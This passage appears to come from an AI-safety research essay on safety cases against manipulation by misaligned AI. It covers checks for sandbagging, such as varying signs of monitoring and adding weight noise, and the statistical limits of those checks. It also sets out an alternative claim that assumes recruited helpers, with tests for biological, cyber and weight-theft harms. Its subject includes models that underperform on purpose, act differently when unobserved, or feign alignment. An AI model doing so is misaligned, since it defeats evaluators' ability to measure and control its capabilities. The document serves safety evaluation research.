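*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* describes several checks for whether a model is holding back. Evaluators can vary the setting and the signs of monitoring to see whether the model suddenly improves when it seems to be unobserved. They can also add random noise to the model's weights. A model that lacks the ability should gradually get worse, while one that is holding back may improve at first, because the noise disrupts the holding back before it damages the ability.

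These checks could expose a model that hides a strong ability, since a jump from 0% to 20% would show up within a few dozen conversations. They are much less useful near the paper's threshold, where evaluators would need roughly 47,000 people in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.05% to 0.1%.

Developers admit to some of this uncertainty. In a pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) included weak deception on complex tasks among its claims but cautioned, "We lack high confidence in our elicitation of these capabilities." Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) assesses manipulation in detail. Its chapter on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance, but the manipulation chapter has no separate section on either.

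### Assuming that the helpers have already agreed

A developer could avoid measuring persuasion by assuming that it works perfectly. The revised technical claim would be that a group using the model is very unlikely to cause the harm, even with willing, skilled helpers who have the access such people normally have.

Let r be the chance that an attacker recruits the necessary helpers, and s the chance that the group then succeeds with the model's help. The chance of harm by this path is r × s, which can't be greater than s. If s is low enough, the inability claim holds no matter how good the model is at recruiting.

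The tests would look quite different from the usual ones:

| Harm | Helpers to assume | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Biological attack | A virologist and a technician with a working laboratory | Do comparably difficult work with a harmless organism |
| Cyber attack | Professional hackers and an employee with an ordinary account | Take over a copy of the target's network, starting from inside |
| Theft of model weights | An engineer with access to the servers | Get a dummy file past the company's real safeguards |

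The participants could be paid professionals who know what the test is for, so nobody would have to deceive them. Evaluators would still have to check whether the model deliberately underperforms on the technical work, but its ability to hide how persuasive it is would no longer matter.

These trials would be expensive, so there would be few of them. If ten expert teams all failed, the developer could say with 95% confidence only that the success rate was below 26%. The developer would therefore have to look at how badly the teams failed as well as how often. Anthropic did something similar when it counted critical errors in virus protocols written by people with PhD-level expertise.

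The larger problem is that many models would fail the test. If professional hackers with an insider's help can take over the network half the time without AI, the claim is false for every model, including GPT-2. The same is probably true of some chemical weapons, since Aum Shinrikyo's chemist made sarin without a model. In the third row of the table, the result depends almost entirely on the company's safeguards, so the test supports a control argument. In a bank run, the attack consists entirely of the willing helpers' withdrawals, so the claim holds only if the bank can survive them.

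Testing the same teams with and without the model would be less likely to overstate what a weak model contributes, but it would miss a model's ability to recruit a team that the attacker could not have assembled alone.

Where s is too high, the developer also has to limit r, which requires the tests on people after all. Suppose the acceptable risk is 0.1% per attacker and a recruited team succeeds 2% of the time. Then r, the chance of recruiting someone over the whole campaign, has to be below 5%. If the attacker could make only one approach, 90 trials without a success would be enough to show this with 99% confidence. If the attacker can approach 100 specialists, each approach has to succeed less than about 0.05% of the time, and the number of trials rises to about 9,000. Anything that reliably stops an attacker after a few approaches, such as specialists reporting the attacker, would make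 the claim much easier to support.

No developer appears to have published a safety case built on this revised claim. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, 2026) comes near it in a case study that combines weapons capabilities and deceptive alignment, in which a model pretends to share its developers' goals. But a safety case can cover deceptive alignment without covering whether the model can recruit a chemist.

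Evidence on Gemini 3 Pro suggests the choice of helpers would change some results. Outside testers of chemical and biological risks found that the model might save technically trained users time, but that it gave less trained users minimal help and sometimes made them worse off. Google also considered early results from a randomized trial by Panoplia Laboratories, which measured whether earlier models helped novices with physical laboratory work. A similar trial with experienced virologists would test the revised claim more directly and would matter most for biological weapons, where even a skilled team may fail.
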